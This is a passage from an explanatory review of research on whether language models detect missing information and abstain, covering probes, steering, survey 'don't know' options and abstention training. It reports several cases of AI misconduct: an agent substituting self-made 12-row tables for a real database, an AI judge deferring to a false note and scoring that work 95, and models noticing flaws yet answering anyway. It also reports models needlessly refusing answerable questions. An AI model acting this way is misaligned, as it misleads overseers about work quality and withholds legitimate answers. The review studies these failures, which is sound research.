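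When asked to explain why the problem was unanswerable, the models gave the right reason for 81% to 99% of the failed attempts. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the models recognised the flaw. But the request reveals that there is a flaw, as Yan and colleagues' direct questions did, so the result shows that the models could find the missing condition when prompted, but not that they had already found it.

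Liu and colleagues also trained linear probes, as Pramono and colleagues did for TRAPSBench. The probes used a model's activations to estimate, while the model reasoned about a problem, whether the problem was answerable. Their accuracy rose as the reasoning continued and was over 80% by the end for most of the models.

The team used these probes to decide when to interrupt the model's reasoning. After each segment, a program checked the probe's estimate of the chance that the problem was unanswerable. If the estimate passed a threshold, the program ended the reasoning and inserted a message. The message warned that information might be missing, told the model not to make assumptions, and instructed it to reply "I don't know" if its reasoning depended on anything undefined.

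On a separate test set, this intervention raised correct abstention from 17% to 61% for the weakest model and from 54% to 78% for the strongest. Accuracy on answerable problems changed little, with results ranging from a loss of 2.5 percentage points to a gain of 0.7. When the program cut the reasoning short without adding the message, Qwen3-8B invented answers to 30% of the unanswerable problems, up from 17% with no intervention.

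The activations were also a better trigger for intervening than the model's own interim answers. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the rate of correct abstention was 74% when the program used the probe, but 42% when it intervened after the model replied "I don't know" at a stopping point. The activations therefore seem to contain information missing from the interim answers.

### Why a probe does not show what the model uses

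A probe that predicts "unanswerable" from a model's activations may be detecting something that correlates with unanswerable questions rather than a representation of the gap. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) examines probes that score 0.97 to 0.99 on a popular set of answerable and unanswerable questions, where 0.5 is guessing. The two kinds of question come from different sources and use different words, and most of the signal was available from the wording alone. On naturally occurring questions with a false assumption, a probe trained on other material scored only 0.65 to 0.67.

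Liu and colleagues use matched pairs of problems, which reduces this difficulty. But their probe reads activations while the model is writing its reasoning. If the model has just written that the definition of ⊗ is missing, the probe may be detecting that sentence. This could partly explain why the probe's accuracy rises over time.

Even a real representation of the gap may have no effect on the reply. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small mathematical example, which is easy to adapt to abstention. Suppose a model calculates a score for each possible reply and chooses the higher one:

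| | Score for answering | Score for abstaining | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information complete | 0 | −2 | Answers |
| Information missing | 0 | −1 | Answers |

The abstention score rises to −1 when information is missing, so a probe can identify every gap by checking whether the score is above −1.5. The model still answers every time because −1 is below 0, the threshold for abstaining. Its replies would be the same if the score did not respond to gaps.

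Adding 1.5 to both abstention scores makes them −0.5 and +0.5, and the model then abstains only when information is missing. A prompt that permits "I don't know" might work similarly, by making abstention more acceptable in general so that a weak signal can determine whether the model abstains. That would fit the large effect of the guided prompt in TRAPSBench, but it is only a possible mechanism.

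To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) applies this test to models that count objects in images. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the network that represent the objects, but replacing those activations did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them did change the answer, although probes could recover little about the count there. A probe can therefore find information that the model does not use at that point, and miss activations that matter.

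Adding a direction to the activations, known as steering, is another such test. For TRAPSBench, Pramono and colleagues found that steering could raise or lower abstention, and *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) chooses its direction for "unanswerable" by how strongly it makes a model abstain. These experiments are better evidence than a probe alone, but they may act on a general tendency to refuse, which could make a model abstain more even if it had not detected a gap. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and conflicts with human values share a component, and that steering with one also affects abstention in the other cases.

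Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared probing and steering in three open models. The direction that best detected a concept was usually not the one that best changed the model's behaviour. For truthfulness and sentiment, the two directions differed in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. The difference was less clear for the concept "unknown".

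They also tested steering toward "unknown" on 4,000 factual questions. Each model gave one main answer and five further samples. They called a wrong main answer an uncertain error if it appeared in at most two of the samples and no sample was correct, and a confident error if it appeared in at least four. Steering raised abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points on the uncertain errors but only 2 to 5 on the confident ones.

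File (d) would probably produce confident errors, because a model that divides 320 by 400 will get 80% in nearly every sample. The small effect on confident errors is therefore the more relevant result. Sadeghi and Becker did not test data files, but if the same pattern held there, amplifying an internal signal would do little where the model has no uncertainty to amplify.

### A warning sign called minor

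Models can also notice a sign of trouble without working out how much it matters. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) studied AI judges that use tools to check other agents' work. In one case, an agent had to analyse a company database with about 300,000 employees and 240,000 current salaries. It created its own tables with 12 rows and analysed those instead.

One judge received a false note that a senior expert had found the work complete. It inspected the 12-row tables and wrote that the agent seemed to have created the source data itself, which it called "the only minor concern". It gave the work 95 out of 100 for completeness. A judge without the note began with the same steps but then counted the rows in the original tables, found that the analysis covered almost none of the employees, and gave a score of 25.

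The first judge noticed where the data came from, something a reader of file (d) would need to ask about, but it did not establish how much was missing. It stopped after 11 tool calls, while the other judge made 30. Both had seen the original tables in a list, so the missing employees were a visible gap for a judge that checked them.

Brown and colleagues chose this case to illustrate judges that stop too early. But in the two Claude models they tested, when a false note made a verdict worse, the judge had usually checked the work and reached the correct conclusion before deferring to the note. This kind of social pressure could make a model ignore a gap it had fully understood, but an analyst who only uploads a survey file applies much less of it.

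A research agent built on DeepSeek V4 Pro dismissed a similar doubt with no such note. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes how the agent generated artificial data and concluded that no model could exceed 85% accuracy on them. The agent raised the possibility that its data were harder than real data, called this "plausible", and then rejected it for reasons that did not address it. An earlier version of the agent's data had produced 100% accuracy, so it had good evidence that the result depended on how it had made the data.

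### When the text describes the selection

Most of this evidence concerns missing objects, deleted conditions and other problems that a reader can find in the material. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to invisible gaps by testing models on selection bias, survivorship bias and confounding, where a third factor affects both things being compared. A model reads a short scenario and judges a causal claim about it. In one, golfers who use a certain brand of ball score better, but they also have more experience and train harder.

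On 1,000 such cases with a flaw, five models identified the flaw 77% to 91% of the time. In 48% to 55% of all cases, they identified it but gave a final answer that did not follow from it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, identified 87.2% of the flaws but gave a consistent final answer in only 32.0% of cases. This appears to be strong evidence that models notice selection and then ignore it.

Other results in the same paper cast doubt on the size of the effect. On a different set of 1,360 cases, also with tempting but unjustified causal claims, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted the wrong claim only 1.5% of the time. The sets differ, and the scoring may too, but it is hard to see why the same model would act on its causal knowledge almost always on this set and only a third of the time on the other. The models tested are also old.

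A model can also name a bias without having detected one. In a smaller test of 100 cases, Claude Haiku 3.5 rejected 96% of the invalid claims but also 60% of the valid ones. If every case in a test is flawed, a model that suspects every claim will seem good at detecting flaws.

The main limitation for invisible gaps is that each scenario contains everything a reader needs to judge the claim. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) includes a version of Berkson's paradox in which a company interviews only candidates with top grades or startup experience. The scenario states this selection rule, so the model must recognise what follows from the rule but doesn't need to suspect that it exists. In the customer survey, this corresponds to file (c), which has a note, not file (d).

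The results differ in CausalGame, which hides the selection. Chen and colleagues classify 68.4% of the agents' sessions as showing neither meaningful experiments nor any identified causal mechanism. Because the grading does not cover the missing drones, this figure is not a detection rate comparable to the 77% to 91% in CausalT5k. But like the published logs, it suggests that models rarely get far enough to notice a selection that nobody has described.

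Researchers do not seem to have tested this with probes yet, and no probe could tell which firm's 80% is wrong. Firms A and B produce identical files, so a model that reads either file with the same prompt has identical activations. A probe could at most show whether the model represents a customer survey as the kind of data that often leaves people out, and researchers would have to check that the probe was not just recognising the topic.

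Written reasoning is easier to check. If a model working on file (d) mentions in its reasoning that some customers may not have replied, then reports 80% without a caveat, it noticed the possible gap but didn't disclose it. If its reasoning contains only the division, it more likely failed to notice, though it could have had a doubt that the written reasoning left out.

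## Does offering "don't know" bring honest abstention or less effort?

A model that detects a gap in its data but gives a figure anyway may do so only because it has no acceptable way to decline. Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether to offer people a way to say they don't know. They can accept "don't know" only when respondents volunteer it, list it among the answers (a no-opinion option), or first ask whether respondents have an opinion (a filter). Filters can greatly reduce the number of people who give an opinion, as one did when people were asked about the invented Public Affairs Act.

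Researchers disagree about why survey respondents choose "don't know" when it is offered. The respondents may have no opinion and would otherwise have made one up, in which case the option keeps non-attitudes out of the results. Or they may have an opinion but choose "don't know" to avoid the work of reporting it, as satisficing theory predicts. The same doubt applies to a model that replies "cannot tell", because it may have found a real gap in the data or just picked an easy reply.

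### Would the missing answers have been random?

The best-known case against offering "don't know" is *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002), by Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues. They analysed nine experiments in three household surveys that offered a no-opinion option to only some people. On a question about party identification, the option raised no-opinion answers from 1.0% to 12.5%.

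If those extra people had no party leaning, similar people in the group without the option must have answered more or less at random. That should have made that group's answers less consistent over time, but they were no less consistent than those of the group with the option.

A test can also find no difference because it is too weak. Krosnick and colleagues therefore simulated what random answers would have done to the results, and found that they would have lowered consistency visibly. A simplified example shows why. Suppose a question has two sides, people with an opinion give the same answer twice 90% of the time, and people without one do so 50% of the time. If 11.5% of respondents have no opinion, the overall rate is:

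0.885 × 90% + 0.115 × 50% = 85.4%

On an evenly split question, that lowers the correlation between the two interviews from 0.80 to 0.71, which a large survey should detect.

Another test used a survey about preventing oil spills. People voted for or against a prevention programme, and the researchers varied its price at random. Votes based on real opinions should depend on the price, and random votes would dilute that effect. Suppose 70% of people with an opinion support the programme at a low price and 40% at a high one. If a fifth of all voters toss a coin instead, support becomes 66% and 42%, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 24. In the actual survey, however, leaving out the no-opinion option did not make votes less sensitive to price.

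Krosnick and colleagues also found that people were more likely to choose the "don't know" option if they had less education, put little effort into the interview, or had already answered many questions. The last pattern is hard to explain by ignorance, since people do not know less at the end of an interview than at the start.

The secret-ballot test is harder to interpret. People who answered in secret chose "no opinion" more often than people who answered aloud. That is consistent with both satisficing, because nobody could hold them accountable for a lazy answer, and honest abstention, because admitting ignorance is less embarrassing in private.

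Gilljam and Granberg (1993), in *Should We Take Don't Know for an Answer?*, found hidden opinions more directly. They asked Swedes three questions about nuclear power and offered "don't know" only on the first. Most people who chose it went on to answer the other two. Those two answers were only about half as consistent with each other as other people's were, yet they correctly predicted roughly three quarters of the group's votes in a referendum, compared with about half expected by chance. The people who chose "don't know" therefore had weaker opinions, but many of them did have one.

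### Who guesses when the option is missing

Many people have some view on party identification and nuclear power. In *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) tested a wider range of subjects. They asked 4,810 Americans online whether they supported each of eight policies, and gave a randomly chosen half of them a "don't know" option. Everyone could skip any question.

People without a "don't know" option skipped only 10 times out of 19,240, while people with the option chose it or skipped 2,868 times, or 15%. Being allowed to leave a question blank was therefore no substitute for a visible option. One respondent, who saw the same question first with the option and later without it, wrote to the researchers that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

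"Don't know" made up 38.5% of answers on the estate tax (a tax on what people leave when they die) and 20% on capital gains tax, but between about 6% and 13% on the other six questions. A majority supported repealing the estate tax when "don't know" wasn't an option, but it was the most common answer when offered.

Among people who took a side, the balance of opinion moved by only about one percentage point on average, which could be chance. The shifts were larger among people who could answer at most one of five factual questions about politics. About half of this group wanted to keep the estate tax when they had to choose, compared with 39% when they could say "don't know". Their answers also moved by 7.2 points on abortion and 5.6 on an infrastructure bill. The best-informed people's answers hardly moved on any of these issues. Elkjær and Wlezien conclude that offering "don't know" matters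 mainly for uninformed people on less salient issues, although abortion is clearly a salient issue.

They attribute the shifts to random guessing, which pulls any result towards 50–50. On the estate tax, guessing may not be enough. When offered the option, 56% of the least-informed people chose "don't know". If that many had tossed a coin, and the rest had split as the people with the option did, support for keeping the tax would have been:

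0.44 × 39% + 0.56 × 50% = 45%

The actual figure was about 49%. The difference is within sampling error, but some people may also have answered from whatever consideration came to mind, as in Zaller and Feldman's account.

People offered a "don't know" option were also more confident in the answers they gave, especially on the estate tax. Elkjær and Wlezien count this as evidence for honest abstention. If people chose "don't know" merely to save effort, as in satisficing theory, the option would not have removed the least certain answers in particular.

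*"Don't Know" Means "Don't Know"* (Luskin and Bullock, 2011) tested factual questions, where guesses are easier to identify. Some researchers had argued that people who say "don't know" often do know, and that surveys should discourage the reply. In two national survey experiments, discouraging it produced many more correct answers to multiple-choice questions, but most of the gain came from lucky guesses. If 100 people who know nothing must choose among four options, about 25 will be right. On open questions, where a blind guess rarely succeeds, the gain reflected real knowledge but was small.

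### Where the two sides agree

Both sides accept that offering a no-opinion option increases non-answers, especially among less informed people and on harder questions. They also accept that leaving it out does little harm when people already have a view. Elkjær and Wlezien recommend leaving it out in many such cases because offering it reduces the number of usable answers.

Researchers still disagree about how many people choose "don't know" honestly and how many choose it to save effort. Elkjær and Wlezien estimate that when the option is missing, 37% of the people who would have chosen it guess at random, and the rest report a real preference. The share who guess is 73% among the least informed and only 4% among the best informed. These estimates assume that people who choose "don't know" to save effort hold the same opinions, on average, as people who answer. If that assumption is roughly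 right, "don't know" is mostly an honest answer among the least informed and mostly a way to save effort among the best informed.

### Neutral options and models' apparent preferences

Most experiments that give models an option to avoid choosing concern preferences. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others, as an earlier study had reported. The model compared every pair of 11 countries. Its answers on a four-point scale with no midpoint produced a ranking, but on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint it chose the midpoint every time, so all the countries tied.

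The ranking therefore depended on the option being absent. The model may still have a preference, because training may have taught it that neutrality is the acceptable reply to such a question. Gilljam and Granberg's respondents also showed leanings once "don't know" was removed.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared models' stated values with their choices in concrete dilemmas. They asked 24 models to rank pairs drawn from 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and allowed the replies "equal preference" and "depends". Depending on the model, 48.2% to 100% of replies were neutral.

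They then ranked the values using only the remaining replies and checked the ranking against the models' choices in two-option dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when it had to take a side on every pair of values and about 0.7 when it could stay neutral. Letting models opt out thus removed answers that poorly predicted their choices in the dilemmas. Krosnick and colleagues had found no such gain in people, though they compared answers to the same question over time rather than two different measures.

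The gain disappeared when models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas. Many stayed neutral nearly every time, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. Mahajan and colleagues attribute the drop to how few choices were left to rank. Those choices are also a selected sample, because they come only from dilemmas in which the model took a side.

A neutral option does not always change the result. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) describes social bias tests that let models reply "skip" or "prefer not to answer". The models used these replies, but the measured preference between groups rarely moved by more than five percentage points. So a model that often declines can still be biased when it does answer.

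### Indifference is not ignorance

A neutral answer can mean that two options are equally good or that the respondent has no idea. *Middle alternatives revisited* describes a British survey that separated these two meanings. People rated their agreement or satisfaction on low-profile subjects such as nanotechnology and genetically modified food. Anyone who chose the "neither" midpoint then had to say whether they had an opinion "right in the middle" or no real opinion. Most said they had no opinion, so the midpoint had let them avoid saying "don't know".

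When data is missing, a model that calls 32% and 92% equally likely is still making a claim about the customers, unlike one that says the file doesn't have enough data to tell. Most of the preference tests don't distinguish between these replies.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, distinguish "indifferent" from "not enough information" when they ask models about a user's preferences. The models had to choose on behalf of an imaginary user. The prompt might say that the user likes risk and has no preference about colour, and then ask which phone case the user would pick. Changing only the user's attitude to risk should not affect the choice of colour. But in five open models, changes like this shifted unrelated choices by more than 15 percentage points in 38% to 76% of 477 test scenarios.

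The models could usually report that the user was indifferent, but as in other cases, they often did not apply that information. A separate set of questions gave 800 combinations of model and question. In 515 of them, the model reported the user's preference with at least 90% accuracy, but its choice still shifted.

Adding "indifferent" to the choices still left large unwanted shifts in some cases. In OLMo-2-32B, it also reduced the response to risk to 13–29% of its normal size where risk was supposed to matter. The model presumably chose "indifferent" for users who did have a preference, much as satisficing theory would predict for people.

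### "Unknown" as a third answer

Factual tests offer a better comparison, because a researcher can check whether the model could have answered. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, four models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no way to abstain, and the researchers recorded each model's confidence. They then asked the same questions with an option to abstain.

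The models mostly abstained on questions where their earlier confidence had been low. Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the other predictors the researchers tested, such as the wording of the question. The researchers also changed the internal signal for confidence in one model, Gemma 3 27B. Raising the signal made the model abstain less, and lowering it had the opposite effect. This supports the view that models use the option honestly, though their confidence can be misplaced. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained only 4% of the time, so the researchers left it out of the analysis.

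The best evidence for the opposite view comes from Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*. They gave three small commercial models 1,000 logic problems whose conclusions were either true or false, then added "Unknown" as a third choice. These are the average results per 100 problems.

| | Right | Wrong | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
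| True or false only | 79 | 21 | – |
| With "Unknown" added | 60 | 6 | 35 |

The "don't know" option removed about 20 right answers and 15 wrong ones. The models scored slightly better without the option if a wrong answer loses one point, but better with it if a wrong answer loses two.

When Ling and colleagues took the option away, the models correctly answered about 66% of the problems they had called unknown. Random guessing would get 50%. If a model can solve a share k of these problems and guesses the rest, then k + (1 − k) ÷ 2 = 0.66, so k is 32%. The researchers conclude that the models could solve the problems, but by this estimate they could solve only about a third and would have guessed the rest.

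When an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" replaced "Unknown", models chose it almost as often. One model's output described using the word "as a placeholder for uncertainty". Adding an extra option was therefore enough to get models to abstain, whatever its label.

On four-option exam questions, however, adding "Unknown" changed little. The kind of problem may explain the difference. In formal logic, "unknown" can be a correct answer, meaning that the premises neither prove nor disprove the conclusion. A model that fails to find a long proof could easily mistake that failure for a gap in the premises. Consistent with this, the models chose "Unknown" more often on longer proofs, and when asked why, they cited the problem rather than their own limitations at least 94.6% of the time. They still chose it much more often where it was correct, and the tendency to overuse it was weaker in larger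 models.

The label can still matter slightly. *SATA-BENCH* (2025) tested three small, older models on questions with several right answers. The models picked answers one at a time until they chose a stopping option. They tended to pick too many answers more often when that option was "I don't know" than when it was "none of the above", but accuracy differed by only about one or two percentage points.

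### Taking the right answer away

These tests show whether a model abstains too often on questions it could answer. Other tests remove the correct option from a multiple-choice question. The list still looks complete, but a model that solves the problem will find that its answer is missing.

*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, 2026) did this with 1,118 mathematics questions. A right answer would earn four points, a wrong one would lose one, and abstaining would earn zero. To separate failing to notice from not knowing, the study looked at questions that a model had answered correctly in every repeated run before the removal. The table shows how often three of the models then picked a wrong option under each of three instructions.

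| Model | Scoring rule only | Also told to abstain if uncertain | Also told to abstain if no option is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31% | 33% | 9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 24% | 22% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 76% | 65% | 46% |

All three models had the option to abstain under every instruction. Mentioning uncertainty changed little for the two better models, while naming the flaw roughly halved GPT-5-mini's errors and cut Gemini's by more than two thirds. Two stronger models were tested with only the last instruction. GPT-5 still picked a wrong option 10% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 19% of the time.

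Changing the penalty from half a point to two points made almost no difference, but the scoring was lenient. If a right answer earns four points and a wrong one loses one, a model gains on average from any answer with more than a 20% chance of being right. A two-point penalty raises that threshold only to 33%. A model that had not considered that the list might be faulty would have had little reason to abstain.

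In the Arctic test, Wilcox and colleagues did not warn the models that the right option might be missing. When it was missing, the models abstained only slightly more often. The increase was statistically clear for only two of the eight models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, at about 11 points each.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results show how small that response was. Sol answered about 58% of the questions correctly when the correct option was present. Assuming it guessed blindly among the four options whenever it lacked the answer, it had the answer to about 44% of the questions. A model that checked its answer against the list should then have abstained on at least 44% of the altered questions, which lacked the correct option, but Sol's abstention rate rose by less than 11 points from almost zero. The 44% is rough because partial knowledge also improves a model's guesses. Even so, Sol seems to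 have chosen the most plausible option without checking whether any was right.

### Who an opt-out can reach

The following inference is this reference's own and does not come from the works cited. An opt-out mainly helps a respondent who already suspects that there is no basis for an answer. It should therefore increase justified abstention more at visible gaps than at invisible ones. As a simple model:

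rise in abstention = share who doubt × (chance that a doubter declines with the option − chance without it)

Suppose a model that doubts its answer declines 20% of the time without an opt-out and 80% of the time with one. If 60% of models doubt their answer to file (b), which has 600 blanks, the opt-out raises abstention there by 36 points. If only 10% doubt their answer to file (d), which looks complete, it raises abstention by 6 points. These percentages are invented, but the increase will be larger for file (b) whenever more models doubt their answer to it than to file (d).

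A filter, which is a separate question such as "Does this file contain what you need?", has the same limit. It makes a model check before answering, but a model that is given 400 complete rows and a satisfaction column will probably answer yes. Even with a filter, some people in Cincinnati gave an opinion on the invented law.

Some evidence supports the inference. Models in the confidence experiment used the "don't know" option mainly when they had been unsure beforehand, and in Kim and Jung's test an opt-out worked much better with a warning about the specific flaw. In TRAPSBench, permission to say "I don't know" raised abstention by 41 points for scenes with visible obstructions and 30 points for scenes without one. The larger gain for visible obstructions was expected, but abstention on the less visible gaps started so low that it grew proportionally more. Neither group of scenes involved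 hidden selection.

In Ling and colleagues' study, models took the opt-out on problems they could have solved, so offering one can produce abstention even when no needed information is missing. An opt-out may also create doubt as well as let models express doubt they already have, because a prompt that allows "cannot tell" implies that some questions have no answer. More specific wording gives a stronger hint. "Cannot tell, because the file may leave out people who did not reply" would probably make many models reconsider file (d), but whoever wrote it would have had to think of the missing customers first.

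Researchers do not seem to have tested a "cannot tell" option on data files with hidden selection. A fair test would use file (d), file (c) with its "respondents only" note, and a complete file such as a payroll, each with and without a general "cannot tell" option. If the inference is right, the option should increase abstention more on file (c) than on file (d). If it increases abstention as much on the payroll as on file (d), it has only made the model more cautious in general.

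## Does training on deleted information carry over to gaps that must be inferred?

A prompt can tell a model that it may decline to answer, but training might change whether the model checks for gaps. Several groups have trained models on unanswerable questions, and the trained models abstain far more often on similar questions. Most of those questions were made by deleting a condition from answerable ones, so their gaps are visible. Such training might also help with file (d) of the customer survey, which has 400 rows and looks complete, but that depends on what the models learn from it.

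### How researchers make questions unanswerable

Deleting part of an answerable question is easy, and the researcher knows exactly what is missing. Kirichenko and colleagues made three of the 20 datasets in AbstentionBench this way. They took mathematics and science questions that begin with background information and removed everything before the final question. For example, a problem might say that a baker sells 12 loaves in the morning and 9 in the afternoon, then ask, "How many loaves did the baker sell?" Only that question would remain, which makes the gap very obvious.

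Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), a different group from the one behind TrustDABench, used subtler edits in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. To build their collection, SUM, they had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite each competition problem by deleting a key condition, making one vague, introducing an impossible one, referring to something the problem never mentions, or deleting the question itself. Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged about 87% of the edits correct. The rest were faulty, so a model trained on SUM will sometimes be rewarded for refusing a question that has an answer.

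*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) describes SQuAD 2.0, an older dataset that leaves the text unchanged and changes the question instead. Crowdworkers wrote 53,775 questions that a given paragraph does not answer. Each question had to be relevant to its paragraph, which had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 whaling treaty without naming it, then mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act. The question asks for the name of the treaty, and a careless reader will give the name of the Act.

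Rajpurkar and colleagues also made unanswerable questions automatically, either by pairing a question with the wrong paragraph or by swapping names, numbers or antonyms in the question. The best model of the time scored 83.0 and 89.6 out of 100 on these two test sets, but 67.6 on the set with human-written questions. Automatic edits seem to leave traces that a model can learn to spot, which is a reason to be cautious about any later test that relies on them.

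Unanswerable questions written by people can also contain cues that give them away. *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020) reports that 89% of SQuAD 2.0's training questions containing "never" are unanswerable, as are 85% of those containing "n't", compared with a third of all its training questions. When the researchers negated answerable questions, a model trained on SQuAD 2.0 wrongly repeated the original answer only 2% of the time, while models trained on other datasets did so 48% to 94% of the time. The SQuAD 2.0 model had probably learned to associate words like "never" with "no answer" rather than to understand negation. This cue can explain only part of its success, since Rajpurkar and colleagues found an added or removed negation in 9 of 100 unanswerable questions.

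*The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (2023) reports that models surpassed human scores on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions, but that models trained on the dataset did poorly in other domains and that naturally occurring unanswerable questions remained hard. *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC* (2018) found that the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 mostly resemble those of a confused questioner, while those in QuAC, a set of dialogues, are mostly questions whose answers are missing from the text.

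*Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) examined 800 naturally occurring cases in six languages. Some were unanswerable only because the search had missed an article containing the answer. In these cases the gap came from how the material reached the reader, as in file (d), but a reader could still see that the text did not answer the question.

### Six reasons to abstain

AbstentionBench brings together more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones. Kirichenko and colleagues group the datasets by the reason for abstaining:

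- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question rests on a false premise.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- The context lacks a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight when the dose is per kilogram.
- The user's intention is unclear.

Selection bias and confounding are not on the list, which the researchers do not claim is exhaustive.

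One study tested 20 models and measured the share of unanswerable questions on which each abstained. Results ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions that nobody can answer to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical cases with missing details. The leading models did well only on questions with unknown answers. Qwen 2.5 32B, the best model overall, still had difficulty with missing context, false premises and subjective questions. In the Llama family, going from 8 to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference. The models are now old, and the judge model that scored the replies agreed with human annotators only 88% of the time, so small differences mean little.

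In the benchmark's best-known result, training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. This figure comes from comparing a DeepSeek R1 model with the Llama model it was built on, and a model called s1.1 with its Qwen base. Abstention fell even in mathematics, where the reasoning models were more accurate. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results at different levels of reasoning effort.

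Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published a version from each stage of training. Training on example answers made the model abstain more often for most of the six reasons, but much less often when the context lacked a detail, perhaps because the examples included few such questions. A later stage, which rewarded correct answers to checkable problems, reduced abstention again.

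A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both reasoning and ordinary models abstain when they should, with little increase in needless abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that the prompt makes models better at reasoning about uncertainty. It also describes in advance which kinds of gap to look for.

### Inventing the missing condition

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a reasoning model for correct final answers, which encourages it to guess when it is unsure. To measure the effect, Shi, Zhao and Song trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems. Every prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused to answer 30% of a separate set of unanswerable word problems before this training and 8% after. The researchers call this drop in refusals the "hallucination tax".

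In one problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. In the original version, the numbers begin with 1, so the erased number is 7. With that condition deleted, four sets of numbers fit, and the erased number could be 7, 21, 37 or 40. As with firms A and B, different histories could have produced the same record. After standard training, the model assumed there had been 18 numbers and answered 37.

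Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones from SUM. The model earned 1 point for correctly answering an answerable problem or refusing an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| | Standard training | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, SUM problems | 1% | 73% |
| Refused, other unanswerable word problems | 1% | 81% |
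| Refused, unanswerable factual questions | 1% | 94% |
| Correct, school word problems | 90% | 88% |
| Correct, 2023 AMC contest problems | 55% | 47% |

The smallest model hardly changed at 10% and needed 30%. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems was about 45%, compared with 55% after standard training.

Although the model had trained only on mathematics, its 94% score is not strong evidence of transfer, because the test contained no answerable questions. A model that refused everything would have scored 100%. The accuracy figures show that the model still answered mathematics problems, but not whether it would still have answered ordinary factual questions.

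The blackboard problem raises a similar doubt. The model trained with SUM refused to answer it, saying that infinitely many combinations would fit, but only four do. The refusal was right although the reason was partly wrong, and the reward did not depend on the reason.

### Rewarding a model for naming what is missing

*Abstain-R1* addresses this by also rewarding the explanation. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model first learned to imitate 4,600 worked examples based on parts of AbstentionBench. It then underwent reinforcement learning on SUM, with about 30% of the problems unanswerable. The model earned 0.3 points for refusing an unanswerable problem and another 0.7 for correctly naming what was missing or wrong. It earned 1 point for correctly answering an answerable problem and lost 1 for refusing one.

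The main test, Abstain-Test, uses the same parts of AbstentionBench as the worked examples, plus held-out SUM problems. Abstain-QA is a multiple-choice test that was not used in training. Subtracting the model's refusals of answerable questions from its refusals of unanswerable ones shows how well it distinguishes the two.

| | Refused, unanswerable | Refused, answerable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
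| Abstain-Test, before | 9.4% | 18.8% | −9.4 |
| Abstain-Test, after | 68.1% | 20.4% | 47.7 |
| Abstain-QA, before | 30.0% | 15.3% | 14.7 |
| Abstain-QA, after | 40.1% | 16.8% | 23.3 |

The difference grew by 57 points on the familiar material and by 9 on the unfamiliar test, so some of the gain carried over, but most did not.

On Abstain-Test, the trained model also named the problem correctly for 55.1% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 46.5% for the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The worked examples contributed more to this result than the extra reward did. Without the extra reward, the model still named the problem correctly 50.2% of the time. Without the worked examples, it did so only 8.5% of the time, though it refused almost as often (65.1%). A model can therefore learn when to refuse without learning to say what is missing.

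Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, which the developers present as evidence that the model kept its other abilities. However, a version trained without unanswerable questions reached 67.5%, which suggests that learning to abstain reduced the gain by about ten points.

Two further results suggest that the improvement comes partly from a greater readiness to refuse. When the developers removed the penalty for needless refusals, refusals rose by 14 points on unanswerable questions and 16 on answerable ones, so the model had become more cautious but no better at telling them apart. The untrained model also apparently had much of the ability already. After seeing five examples in its prompt, only one of them unanswerable, it refused 59.2% of the unanswerable questions and named the problem for 44.4%, up from 0.6%.

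### Rewarding shorter reasoning

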